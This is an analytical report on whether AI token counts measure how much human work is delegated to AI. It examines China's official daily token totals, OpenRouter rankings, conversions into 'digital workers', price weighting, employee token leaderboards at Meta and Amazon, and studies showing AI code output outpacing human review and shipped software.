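ByteDance's published total of 180 trillion tokens could represent very different amounts of delegation, depending on the mix of uses. The total would be the same whether 26 million coding agents were working all day, doing a great deal of what programmers used to do, or people were making clips to amuse their friends, which delegates very little work or authority.

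### China's national count

China's government announces a national token total, which Brookings and others have so far only proposed for the United States. Most of the figures come from Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy. TechNode (2025) reported his figures for early 2024 and June 2025, and the Fujian provincial government (2026) reported his figure for the start of 2025, from a conference in Fuzhou. *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿* (陈, 2026) covered the press conference where Liu gave the totals for the end of 2025 and March 2026.

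| Date | Tokens a day | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion | About 10-fold in a year |
| June 2025 | Over 30 trillion | About 30-fold in six months |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | About 3.3-fold in six months |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | 1.4-fold in three months |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | 3.6-fold in three months |

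The National Bureau of Statistics uses the same series. One of its deputy heads repeated the March figure in April 2026, according to TechNode (2026). Jiang (2026), in *'Token economy' emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*, also credits the bureau with the earlier figures. The National Data Administration seems more likely to compile the count, with the bureau passing it on, since Liu was announcing totals in 2025.

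It is much less clear where the agency gets its data. The announcements give a total but don't name the companies that report, or say whether the total counts repeated input or includes foreigners' use of Chinese models. The growth rates in the table are erratic, possibly because coverage changed. Use may have grown 30-fold in the first half of 2025 and then slowed sharply, but the series would look much the same if several large companies had started reporting that spring.

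Commentators trying to reconstruct the total have reached opposite conclusions. SUFE questions the source of the 140 trillion tokens reported for March 2026, because the known totals of the main Chinese cloud platforms, including those of Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, fall far short of it. 虎嗅网 suggests that if ByteDance accounts for 180 trillion of June's 500 trillion tokens, the remaining 320 trillion seems low for Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, the telecom companies and developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, given how many chips they have. Both discrepancies could come from mixing narrow and broad counts.

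China has begun to treat tokens as something to trade as well as count. Liu has called them "settlement units" that are "measurable, priceable, and tradable", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026). Officials were still discussing standards for tokens when that article appeared in June, and a Xinhua essay of 3 December described the standards for metering and billing as still under development. The telecom companies' monthly packages also use different units. China Telecom sells 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan, while China Mobile's Hubei branch sells 18,000 calls of any length for an introductory 7.9 yuan.

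The officials who publish the count have an interest in its growth. Liu said the rise showed that AI was moving from conversation to agents that can decide and act, and that his agency's work on datasets was paying off. 人民日报 said that a higher volume of tokens means AI is providing more valuable services. Liu's first point is close to the claim that token totals track delegation. He may be right that agents account for much of the growth, but the total can't confirm this because it doesn't separate agents from chat and video.

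People can't be reading most of these tokens. Jiang notes that 140 trillion a day is about 100,000 for every person in China, which is at least 50,000 characters by the rule in 人民日报. The June figure would be more than three times as much. Most of the tokens must therefore be input, text that passes between programs, or images and video.

The June figure is also large compared with China's hardware. The 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity that China reported for the end of June could perform at most about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Kimi K2.6 needs 80 billion FLOP per token with a context of 8,000 tokens. If each of the 500 trillion tokens needed that much, they would take 21% of the daily maximum. Chips rarely achieve more than 30% of their peak, so this would occupy at least 70% of the country's AI capacity and leave little for training. The count could still be right, because many requests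 go to models much smaller than Kimi K2.6, and cached input takes very little computation.

China's figure of 500 trillion tokens a day comes to 5.8 billion a second. If that figure is right, the estimate Epoch AI cited of 5 billion tokens a second for all the world's providers must be too low or have a narrower scope.

### Did Chinese use more than triple in three months?

The rise from 140 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a day between March and June 2026 may come largely from a wider definition. For June, 观察者网 gives 175 trillion for the "officially monitored" core and 500 trillion for a broader estimate. If the March figure was also a core count, growth under the same definition was only 25%. Over a year, growth of 25% a quarter would multiply the total by 2.4, compared with more than 160 if it grew 3.6-fold each quarter.

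The 175 trillion figure comes only from that one article, which doesn't name the agency that did the monitoring. Official statements support the higher figure better. In mid-July a spokesman for the National Bureau of Statistics said that daily use had reached 数百万亿 ("several hundred trillion"), which would be an unusual way to describe 175 trillion. In late August TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) relayed a figure of over 500 trillion for June, crediting state television for its image. 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated the figure in an article on an industry ministry plan. Neither article mentions a change in the scope of the count.

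CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, gave the most specific figure in a report of 23 October. According to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an AI-written summary of the report, China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, nearly four times the level of December 2025. That implies at least 125 trillion a day in December, compared with the National Data Administration's figure of 100 trillion, so CAICT may well have been using a somewhat broader count all along. If it applied the same definition in both months, use grew almost fourfold in half a year.

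But these figures are hard to reconcile. If the core grew from 100 trillion in December to 175 trillion in June while the broader total grew from 125 trillion to 500 trillion, use outside the core would have risen from 25 trillion to 325 trillion, a factor of 13 in six months. Such growth would be extraordinary for all use outside the core in a whole country, although individual companies have grown that fast. 虎嗅网 reports that the developer MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January.

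Two other facts suggest that scope accounts for at least some of the jump. ByteDance's own total for June, 180 trillion, is larger than the supposed national core, so a core of 175 trillion would have to leave out much of what ByteDance counts. Google's and OpenAI's totals grew 2 to 2.5-fold in about half a year, and China's would have too, had its growth from December to March continued for six months. A 3.6-fold rise in three months is much faster than that, though cheap agents could have caused some of it. The Jamestown Foundation describes a nationwide craze in early 2026 for running the open-source agent OpenClaw continuously.

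Officials were using different numbers that summer. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that CAICT's deputy head was still citing the March figure on 18 July, days after the statistics bureau had spoken of several hundred trillion. He may have been using the latest total he had.

On this evidence, 25% growth and 3.6-fold growth are both possible, but neither is confirmed. Anyone using the series to track delegation should show a break between March and June. The National Data Administration could settle the question by publishing the March figure under the June definition, or the June figure under the March definition.

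The published count has barely changed since. At a conference in October, a Tencent executive said that China was averaging more than 500 trillion tokens a day by July, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). On 17 November, state television still gave "over 500 trillion" as the latest figure, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). Xinhua's December essay says only that use has reached the hundred-trillion level. Use has almost certainly grown since June, but officials release figures when they have a milestone to announce, so the series is poorly suited to detecting gradual change.

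### What OpenRouter's rankings describe

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one interface, publishes weekly token counts for each model. Newspapers often treat its rankings as a contest between countries. People's Daily's *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026) reported that Chinese models had taken the top six places in a week of early April, with 12.27 trillion tokens. 袁 (2026), in *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位*, presented OpenRouter's total for a week in June, 46.7 trillion, as the total for all the world's large models.

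OpenRouter's total covers only a small part of AI use. China's official count for a single day in June was more than ten times as large, and Google's products process about 750 trillion tokens in a week. Most use of AI never passes through OpenRouter, because people open an app or a website and large companies usually buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. An industry analyst quoted by 袁 attributes the Chinese lead partly to WeChat, short-video apps and government services. But companies that build AI into their own apps don't need an outside marketplace to reach it, so that use presumably doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

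The national labels also describe where a model comes from, not where its users live. SUFE points out that many users of Chinese models on OpenRouter are developers outside China. When a programmer in Brazil switches from an American model to DeepSeek, the Chinese share rises, even though people in China use no more AI than before and the programmer delegates no more work.

Even each country's share of tokens depends on how it is calculated. For the June week, 袁 attributes 18.81 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 5.76 trillion to American models. The sum, 24.57 trillion, leaves nearly half of the platform's total unassigned, perhaps because the national figures cover only the most popular models. Chinese models had 40% of all tokens that week but 77% of those assigned to either country. 观察者网 puts their share at 65% of tokens in September but only 30% of developers' spending, because they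 are much cheaper per token.

OpenRouter is small enough that a single model can shift its rankings. Before the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it tested the model on the platform, where it used more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week. That was a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter at the time, and more than all the Chinese models in 袁's figures had used in the June week. Zhipu said Chinese-made chips handled every request, so the computation would count towards China's inference volume even if the developers who sent the requests, and any work they delegated, were abroad.

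## Converting tokens into hours of human work

Converting a token total into days of human work requires dividing it by the number of tokens AI needs to do one day of that work. Nobody has measured this rate for AI use as a whole. Researchers have estimated it from the speed of human thought, tests on software tasks and their own AI bills, and the published estimates differ by a factor of more than 5,000.

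### How Epoch AI arrived at 7 million digital workers

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 started from two counts of daily tokens. The first, calculated from chips, was 10 to 100 trillion. For the second, Epoch AI assumed that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and that the developer interface added a quarter as many tokens again. This gave a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two counts gave a median of 19 trillion. OpenAI's own figure for the interface that month was 8.6 trillion a day, about twice Epoch AI's assumption. Using it would raise the second count to about 25 trillion, a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the next step.

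Epoch's first conversion rate is based on the speed of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 182,000 words in eight hours, which is about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, is worth the same as a token of human thought, but it can be worth more or less. In translation, for instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

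The second rate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal eight hours of work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

Epoch combined the two rates to get a median of 7 million digital workers, with an interval spanning a factor of 750. The median is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, so the rate based on thinking seems to have barely changed it.

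A "digital worker" is a unit of work volume, not a count of employees AI could replace. Epoch stressed that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because the estimate covers only tasks that AI can do. This restriction still mattered a year later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

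### The older method, based on the brain

Some earlier estimates divided computing capacity by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. A common figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought this would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

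OpenAI had about 10²⁵ FLOP a day for inference. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second uses 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 24 hours, so OpenAI's inference compute would equal about 116,000 workers, or about one sixtieth of Epoch's median of 7 million. (Epoch's article puts the gap at around 500-fold, which doesn't fit its own figures.) Counting only an eight-hour working day triples the result to about 350,000, still a twentieth of Epoch's median.

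The brain-based method assumes that software needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. Current models seem to need much less for the tasks they can do. At Epoch's 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a METR day of work takes between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁹ for eight hours of brain activity. A brain also does much that no software task requires, such as controlling a body. The method was designed for forecasting AI that could do everything people do, and it is of little use for measuring the narrower range of work that AI does now.

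### Newer figures for a working day

Agents have made it harder to estimate how many tokens correspond to an hour of human work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents used, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round code reasoning problem. Token use can also differ 30-fold between two runs of the same prompt, according to research cited in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026).

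RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, is a frequently used source. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed quotes its averages for an eight-hour agent run, which used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens and cost $123. Human experts were paid about $1,855 for the same length of time. However, an agent doesn't necessarily do eight hours of human work in eight hours. Milkweed estimates from METR's cost data and rental prices that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2024 could have supplied the labour of about 8 million people.

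*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an article on the personal blog 01.me, assumes that a month of work (160 hours) takes 57.6 million output tokens. That is 2.9 million per eight-hour day, or exactly 100 per second. This rate describes how fast a model writes and is little guide to how much writing a job requires. The article estimated a worldwide total of 6.8 million AI workers for early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch had estimated for OpenAI alone.

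The best evidence for office work comes from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts use agents to build financial models, draw charts and study company earnings. The firm published a few examples comparing the token cost of a task with the cost of having a person do it. It estimates that it spends about $0.99 per million tokens, counting input and output together, on agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By a reader's rough calculation from the examples, agents can do eight hours of analyst work for $7 to $30, or about 7 to 30 million tokens.

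That calculation was a response to an online forecast of AI's electricity use, which had assumed 40 million to 1.3 billion tokens per working day. After seeing one company's examples, the forecaster lowered the central estimate from about 140 million to about 10 million, which shows how little evidence there had been before.

| Basis | Tokens per working day | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | Words thought |
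| RE-Bench run | 0.5 million | Output |
| METR software tasks | 0.8–8 million | Priced by Epoch as output |
| 01.me's assumption | 2.9 million | Output |
| Coding agent running all day, from 观察者网 | 7 million | Not stated |
| Analyst tasks at SemiAnalysis | 7–30 million | Input and output |
| RE-Bench run | 29.5 million | Input and output |
| Electricity forecast, first version | 40–1,300 million | Not stated |

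From 240,000 to 1,300 million is a factor of about 5,400. Leaving out the forecast's abandoned range reduces this to about 125.

Much of the remaining spread depends on whether input tokens are counted. The table lists the same RE-Bench run twice, and counting its input makes the total 59 times as high. The ratio of input to output is higher still at SemiAnalysis, at about 300 to 1 when staff use the agent Claude Code. If its analyst tasks have a similar ratio, a working day takes only 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens, fewer than the number of tokens a person thinks in a day. A conversion rate can therefore be used only with a total that counts tokens in the same way.

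SemiAnalysis's own token use also raises doubts about its examples. The firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee each month, or nearly 240 million per working day. If 7 to 30 million tokens did a day's human work, AI would be adding the work of 8 to 34 people for each employee. That is hard to believe as an average, although a few employees use far more than the rest. More likely, the published examples were among the more efficient uses, and much of the rest went to tasks nobody would have paid an analyst to do.

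### Converting China's 500 trillion tokens a day

Applying these rates to a token total without checking what it includes can give misleading results. China's official total for June 2026 was 500 trillion tokens a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that equals the work of about 2 billion people, more than China's population. METR's range gives 60 to 625 million workers, and even 60 million would be a surprisingly large amount of work for AI to be doing in one country in mid-2026.

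Neither result is credible, mainly because the official total probably includes input tokens, whereas Epoch applied these rates to output tokens. If China's use resembled ordinary chat, with about eight input tokens for each output token, about 56 trillion of the 500 trillion tokens would be output. If it resembled SemiAnalysis's coding agents, less than 2 trillion would be. The result could be anywhere from 200,000 to 230 million workers, depending on which case and which of Epoch's two rates is used.

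Even the corrected range is too high because it includes video. Most people who use AI to make clips for their friends would never have hired a film crew, so the tokens in those clips don't represent work that AI has taken over from people.

The analyst rate does include input tokens, so its scope may be closer to that of China's total. Using it gives an estimate of 17 to 71 million workers. That would be right only if the whole country used AI the way a research firm does, but the total also covers chatbots, video and programs that sort documents. A better estimate would require the total broken down by kind of use, with a separate rate for each.

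### Why the rate changes from year to year

As the first section noted, a constant proportional error doesn't affect a growth rate. But tokens per working day won't stay constant, because several changes in how AI works raise or lower it.

Reasoning increases the number of tokens a model uses per hour of human work. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analyzed benchmark runs by 27 model configurations and found that hidden reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost of the median run with reasoning switched on. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does, so the rate can change without a change of model. The paper's figures imply that, on a test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2 used almost six times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its medium setting, and its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher.

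Better models usually push the rate down. Tunguz collected comparisons of tokens per task between pairs of models:

| Newer model | Compared with | Change in tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet | −76% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −25% |
| Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.5 | −74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +47% |

If the same work takes 76% fewer tokens, anyone who kept using the old rate would conclude that AI was doing about a quarter of the work. The 47% increase for Opus 4.7 has a different cause, a new tokeniser that splits text into smaller pieces. One person Tunguz quotes counted 1.46 times as many tokens for text, which would account for nearly all of the increase. That part of the increase reflects no extra thinking or work.

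When AI takes on new kinds of work, the average number of tokens per hour of human work can rise even if existing work takes fewer tokens. Suppose that in the first year AI does 100 hours of easy work at 100,000 tokens an hour. In the second year the same amount of easy work takes only 50,000 tokens an hour, but models have become good enough to also do 100 hours of hard work at 1 million tokens an hour. The total rises from 10 million tokens to 105 million. Converting the second year's total at the first year's rate would give 1,050 hours of work, although AI did only 200, because the average rate has risen more than fivefold.

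One long task can take more tokens than several short ones that would occupy a person for the same total time, because agents resend their working text at every step.

Some new work also has no human equivalent. SemiAnalysis says it gives agents some tasks it couldn't have done before. Any estimate of how long a person would have needed for these tasks is a guess about work no person was going to do. This may not matter much for measuring the amount of AI activity, but the hours don't measure work that people have handed over.

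A statistics office could correct part of the drift by running a fixed set of tasks on current models every few months and updating the rate, much as it tracks prices with a basket of goods. The method in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* suggests this could be fairly cheap. The paper used a single trial run of an unfamiliar programming task, costing eleven cents, to predict how many tokens the task would take under other instructions and effort settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. But a fixed set would miss tasks that AI has only recently become able to do, and those may account for much of the growth. The set would need new tasks regularly, and someone would have to decide how much weight each one gets.

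### Counting hours or agents instead

Instead of counting tokens, researchers can estimate how long each request would have taken a person. OpenAI did this for Codex, estimating that by May 2026, 80.6% of the individual users it sampled had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. A new tokeniser or a longer chain of reasoning wouldn't change such an estimate. But the figure includes users who made only one such request, so it doesn't show how many hours of work users delegated. OpenAI could presumably publish the hours, since it already estimates them, but outsiders can't estimate them because they can't see the requests.

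Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate the number of agents from projected 2025–2027 shipments of the memory used in AI chips. They work out how many chips could be built with that memory and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Because it can run for 168 hours a week, they count each agent as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks.

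The result is 140 to 700 million full-time workers if the agents run on today's most capable models, and about 8 billion if they run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Instead of using a figure for tokens per working day, this method assumes that an hour of an agent's time equals an hour of a person's. Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people, with results of varying quality. The choice of model alone changes the result by a factor of 11 to 57. All of these estimates measure capacity, so they would be the same even if most of the agents were idle.

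Li and Bye check the estimate against revenue. If just a fifth of the computation were sold at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, prices will have to fall or many of those agents will never run.

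### Weighting tokens by price

Another way to make tokens comparable is to weight each one by its price, since a customer who pays more for a token presumably expects more from it. Weighting by price also makes repeated input count for less, because providers charge very little for text they have cached. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but only $0.50 per million cached input tokens. At SemiAnalysis's blended price of $0.99 per million, a million of its agents' tokens cost about as much as 40,000 output tokens.

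Comparing ByteDance with OpenAI shows how much weighting can matter. The revenue figures below, from 虎嗅网, are annualised and date from the end of July 2026.

| | ByteDance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | 180 trillion (June) | 22 trillion (April, developer interface only) |
| Annualised revenue | About $4 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Revenue per million tokens | $0.06 | $5 |

ByteDance processes eight times as many tokens as OpenAI but has a tenth of the revenue. The resulting 80-fold gap in revenue per token is misleading because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, but its token count excludes ChatGPT.

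Differences in scope can't explain the whole gap. To earn as little per token as ByteDance, OpenAI would have to process 1,800 trillion tokens a day, more than three times China's official national total. So OpenAI almost certainly earns more per token, but probably far less than 80 times as much.

Comparisons with a common scope suggest a smaller difference between Chinese and foreign models in general. According to 观察者网, Chinese models accounted for 65% of tokens on OpenRouter in September but only 30% of spending, which implies that all other models cost about 4.3 times as much per token. CAICT, the Chinese research institute, compared typical prices. 金融界 reports that CAICT's average was 13.46 yuan for Chinese models in 2026, presumably per million tokens, and about 117.8 yuan for foreign ones, nearly nine times as much. ByteDance's revenue is roughly 0.4 yuan per million tokens, about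 a thirtieth of the Chinese average, which suggests that most of its tokens are free, cached or heavily discounted.

An American token may not do four or nine times as much work as a Chinese one. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but 虎嗅网 suggests that American companies sell faster responses, while Chinese companies sell large volumes cheaply. A hospital that pays extra for an answer in two seconds gets the same work done as one that waits a minute.

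Price changes are a bigger problem when the aim is to track a trend. After two years of price war, CAICT's average price for Chinese models almost doubled in 2026, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025. An index that weighted tokens by current prices would also have almost doubled, even if people had used AI just as they had before.

A company's revenue per token can also fall. MiniMax's token volume grew 20-fold between January and July 2026, while its annualised revenue rose from about $150 million in February to more than $800 million in August. Its revenue per token fell to roughly a quarter of what it had been, even though average Chinese prices nearly doubled that year. The extra tokens may have come mostly from agents rereading cached text, or from customers on cheap plans. The work MiniMax's models did could have grown as much as its token volume, only as much as its revenue, or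 by something in between.

Over longer periods, the main problem is that AI of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price was falling 13-fold a year. If people responded by having AI do 13 times as much work, their spending would stay the same, and an index based on spending would show no growth. This is a serious flaw in a measure meant to detect gradual delegation, because falling prices lead people to delegate more.

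Economists usually adjust for falling prices by converting spending into constant prices, which requires knowing how fast the price of equivalent goods has changed. Estimates for AI differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the cost of solving problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell 3.2-fold a year, and another that token prices for a given level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Over two years, a statistician who assumed a 13-fold annual fall would report 16 times as much growth in AI work as one who assumed a 3.2-fold fall.

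Weighting by price leaves out free use and also undercounts companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware. These companies pay for machines and electricity but have no price per token. Wani and colleagues calculated a cost per token by dividing the cost of a server by the number of tokens it can produce. For six models, this cost ranged from 1/26 to 1/2 of what a cloud provider charges for the same tokens. If a large company moved its agents from a cloud service to its own servers, its weight in the index could fall by more than 90% even if the agents did the same amount of work.

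Price weighting works best over short periods within one organisation. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the agent use of OpenAI's researchers at the prices OpenAI charges developers, which puts a price on use the researchers don't pay for. List prices have little time to change over a few months, so the doubling is good evidence that the researchers' use of agents is growing very quickly. Finding out whether the hours of human work are doubling too would require a separate study of the researchers' tasks.

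## When token use rises faster than useful output

Converting tokens into hours of work assumes that somebody wanted the work done. In early 2026, several large technology companies gave employees a reason to use tokens even when they had no useful work for an AI to do.

### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, that ranked colleagues by token use. It listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that use on the dashboard exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user averaged 281 billion. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* adds that some people left agents running for hours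 to raise their numbers. In *Agentics / Tech Things*, the blogger theahura (2026) says a friend at Meta had two agents talk to each other all day.

Accounts differ on whether the 60 trillion tokens cover all of Meta's 85,000 or so employees or only the 250 on the list. The summary above Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) attributes them to the 250, but the article itself attributes them to the whole leaderboard. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes The Information's original report, which says that the leaderboard combined the use of more than 85,000 people. The smaller group is also unlikely because 250 people would have to average 240 billion tokens each, or 85% of what the top user managed, and use is rarely that even. The total is almost certainly for all staff, which makes it about 700 million tokens per person, a seventh of what SemiAnalysis uses per employee in a month.

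The leaderboard came down two days after the news broke. Meta said the leaderboard's creator chose to take it down, and the company has a separate official dashboard for software engineers. In May, Meta announced that it was laying off nearly 8,000 people. According to Huxiu, which cites Reuters, 26 employees sued in July, alleging that the company had used token counts and other measures of AI activity in its layoffs. They said the system kept recording during sick and parental leave, which lowered people's scores. Meta denies wrongdoing and says people made the decisions. A judge refused to halt the layoffs, and the dispute has gone to arbitration.

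Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some employees ran unnecessary tasks on MeshClaw, the company's tool for creating agents that work in its software, to increase their token counts. Amazon had told staff that the counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees feared managers were watching anyway.

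In May Amazon closed Kirorank, an unofficial ranking that employees had been climbing this way. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* says that the company switched to "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. On 27 October Amazon published Terkowitz's (2026) memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls token use a "deeply flawed" metric that could raise costs if managers made it a target, but also says that such metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and probably will for some time. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo encourages managers to check whether the heaviest users on each team are also producing more.

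### Would a national total have the same problem?

This is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A national statistic is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because engineers aren't rewarded for raising the country's total. But padding inside companies still enters that total. Tom's Hardware points out that tokens used as padding still take real time on a chip, so an estimate based on chips would include them, as a token count would.

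The amount of padding was probably small. Meta's 60 trillion tokens come to 2 trillion a day. If half were padding, a deliberately high guess, that would be 1 trillion a day, which is less than 1% of Google's broad count in May but about 5% of the total for OpenAI's developer interface in April. Padding could therefore distort a narrow count more, especially if many of the biggest customers run leaderboards at the same time. Leaderboards also appeared and vanished within months, so a monthly series might show delegation surging in spring and stalling in summer when only incentives within companies had changed.

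Some of the waste may have been intentional. theahura argues that executives knew token targets would lead to useless activity and accepted it to get reluctant senior engineers to try the tools. If so, a rise in token use might be a sign of later delegation, but it wouldn't measure delegation at the time.

The organisations that report token totals are a bigger worry than the people who use the tokens. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in the technology they were urging employees to use. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. A company that wants to show investors strong demand can include more products in its count, or count cached input. If a government taxed tokens, or restricted AI when the total passed some level, the same company would have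 a reason to leave these out. The totals are therefore most accurate when nothing depends on them, but they are of little use as a warning of gradual disempowerment unless governments act on them.

### Twice the code changes at twelve times the cost

Tokens are unusually easy to inflate, but people don't always game a measure that their employer rewards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. Developers opened an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise.

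The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers consider this evidence against gaming, but they note that none of it shows how valuable the added code was.

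It is also unclear exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, while allowing for changes that affected everyone, gives a gain of about 1.5-fold. Comparing heavy users with light users would have been misleading because early adopters were already far more productive before they had the tools. The correlation Amazon reports between token use and output could arise in the same way.

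Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly token spending on Claude Code, the company's main coding agent by then, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. Total AI use probably rose less than Claude Code spending, because these figures exclude spending on Cursor. Many developers had been using that tool, which the company dropped in February 2026.

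Total output may be the wrong comparison for tracking delegation. Over the whole study, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. If that share was 10% in July 2025, then with total output up 1.7-fold, the number of AI-written pull requests would have risen about 15-fold, almost as much as spending on tokens. Token use can therefore be a fairly good guide to how much of the coding people have left to AI, even when it is a poor guide to how much more software a company produces.

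As output doubled, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. A count of merged pull requests does not measure this decline in human checking.

### From lines of code to software people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined the gap between activity and output using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately.

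The table shows the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program packaged for others to use.

| Activity per developer | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
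| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Token counts are most similar to lines of code, which grew more than any other measure. Anyone who used lines of code to measure finished software would have vastly overestimated the effect.

The researchers attribute the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it, and more code does little to replace that effort. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that the two are poor substitutes for each other. If both have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, a stage works like this:

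**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

When code and human effort both equal 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Increasing the code a thousandfold raises output by only 26%, and adding more makes almost no difference.

This limit holds only while people do the later stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. As people delegate more of the checking to AI, output could start to catch up with token use. A narrowing gap between tokens and output could therefore be a warning sign of declining human influence, even though a company would see it as a gain in efficiency.

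Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but changed little on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't reach even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which is a large omission.

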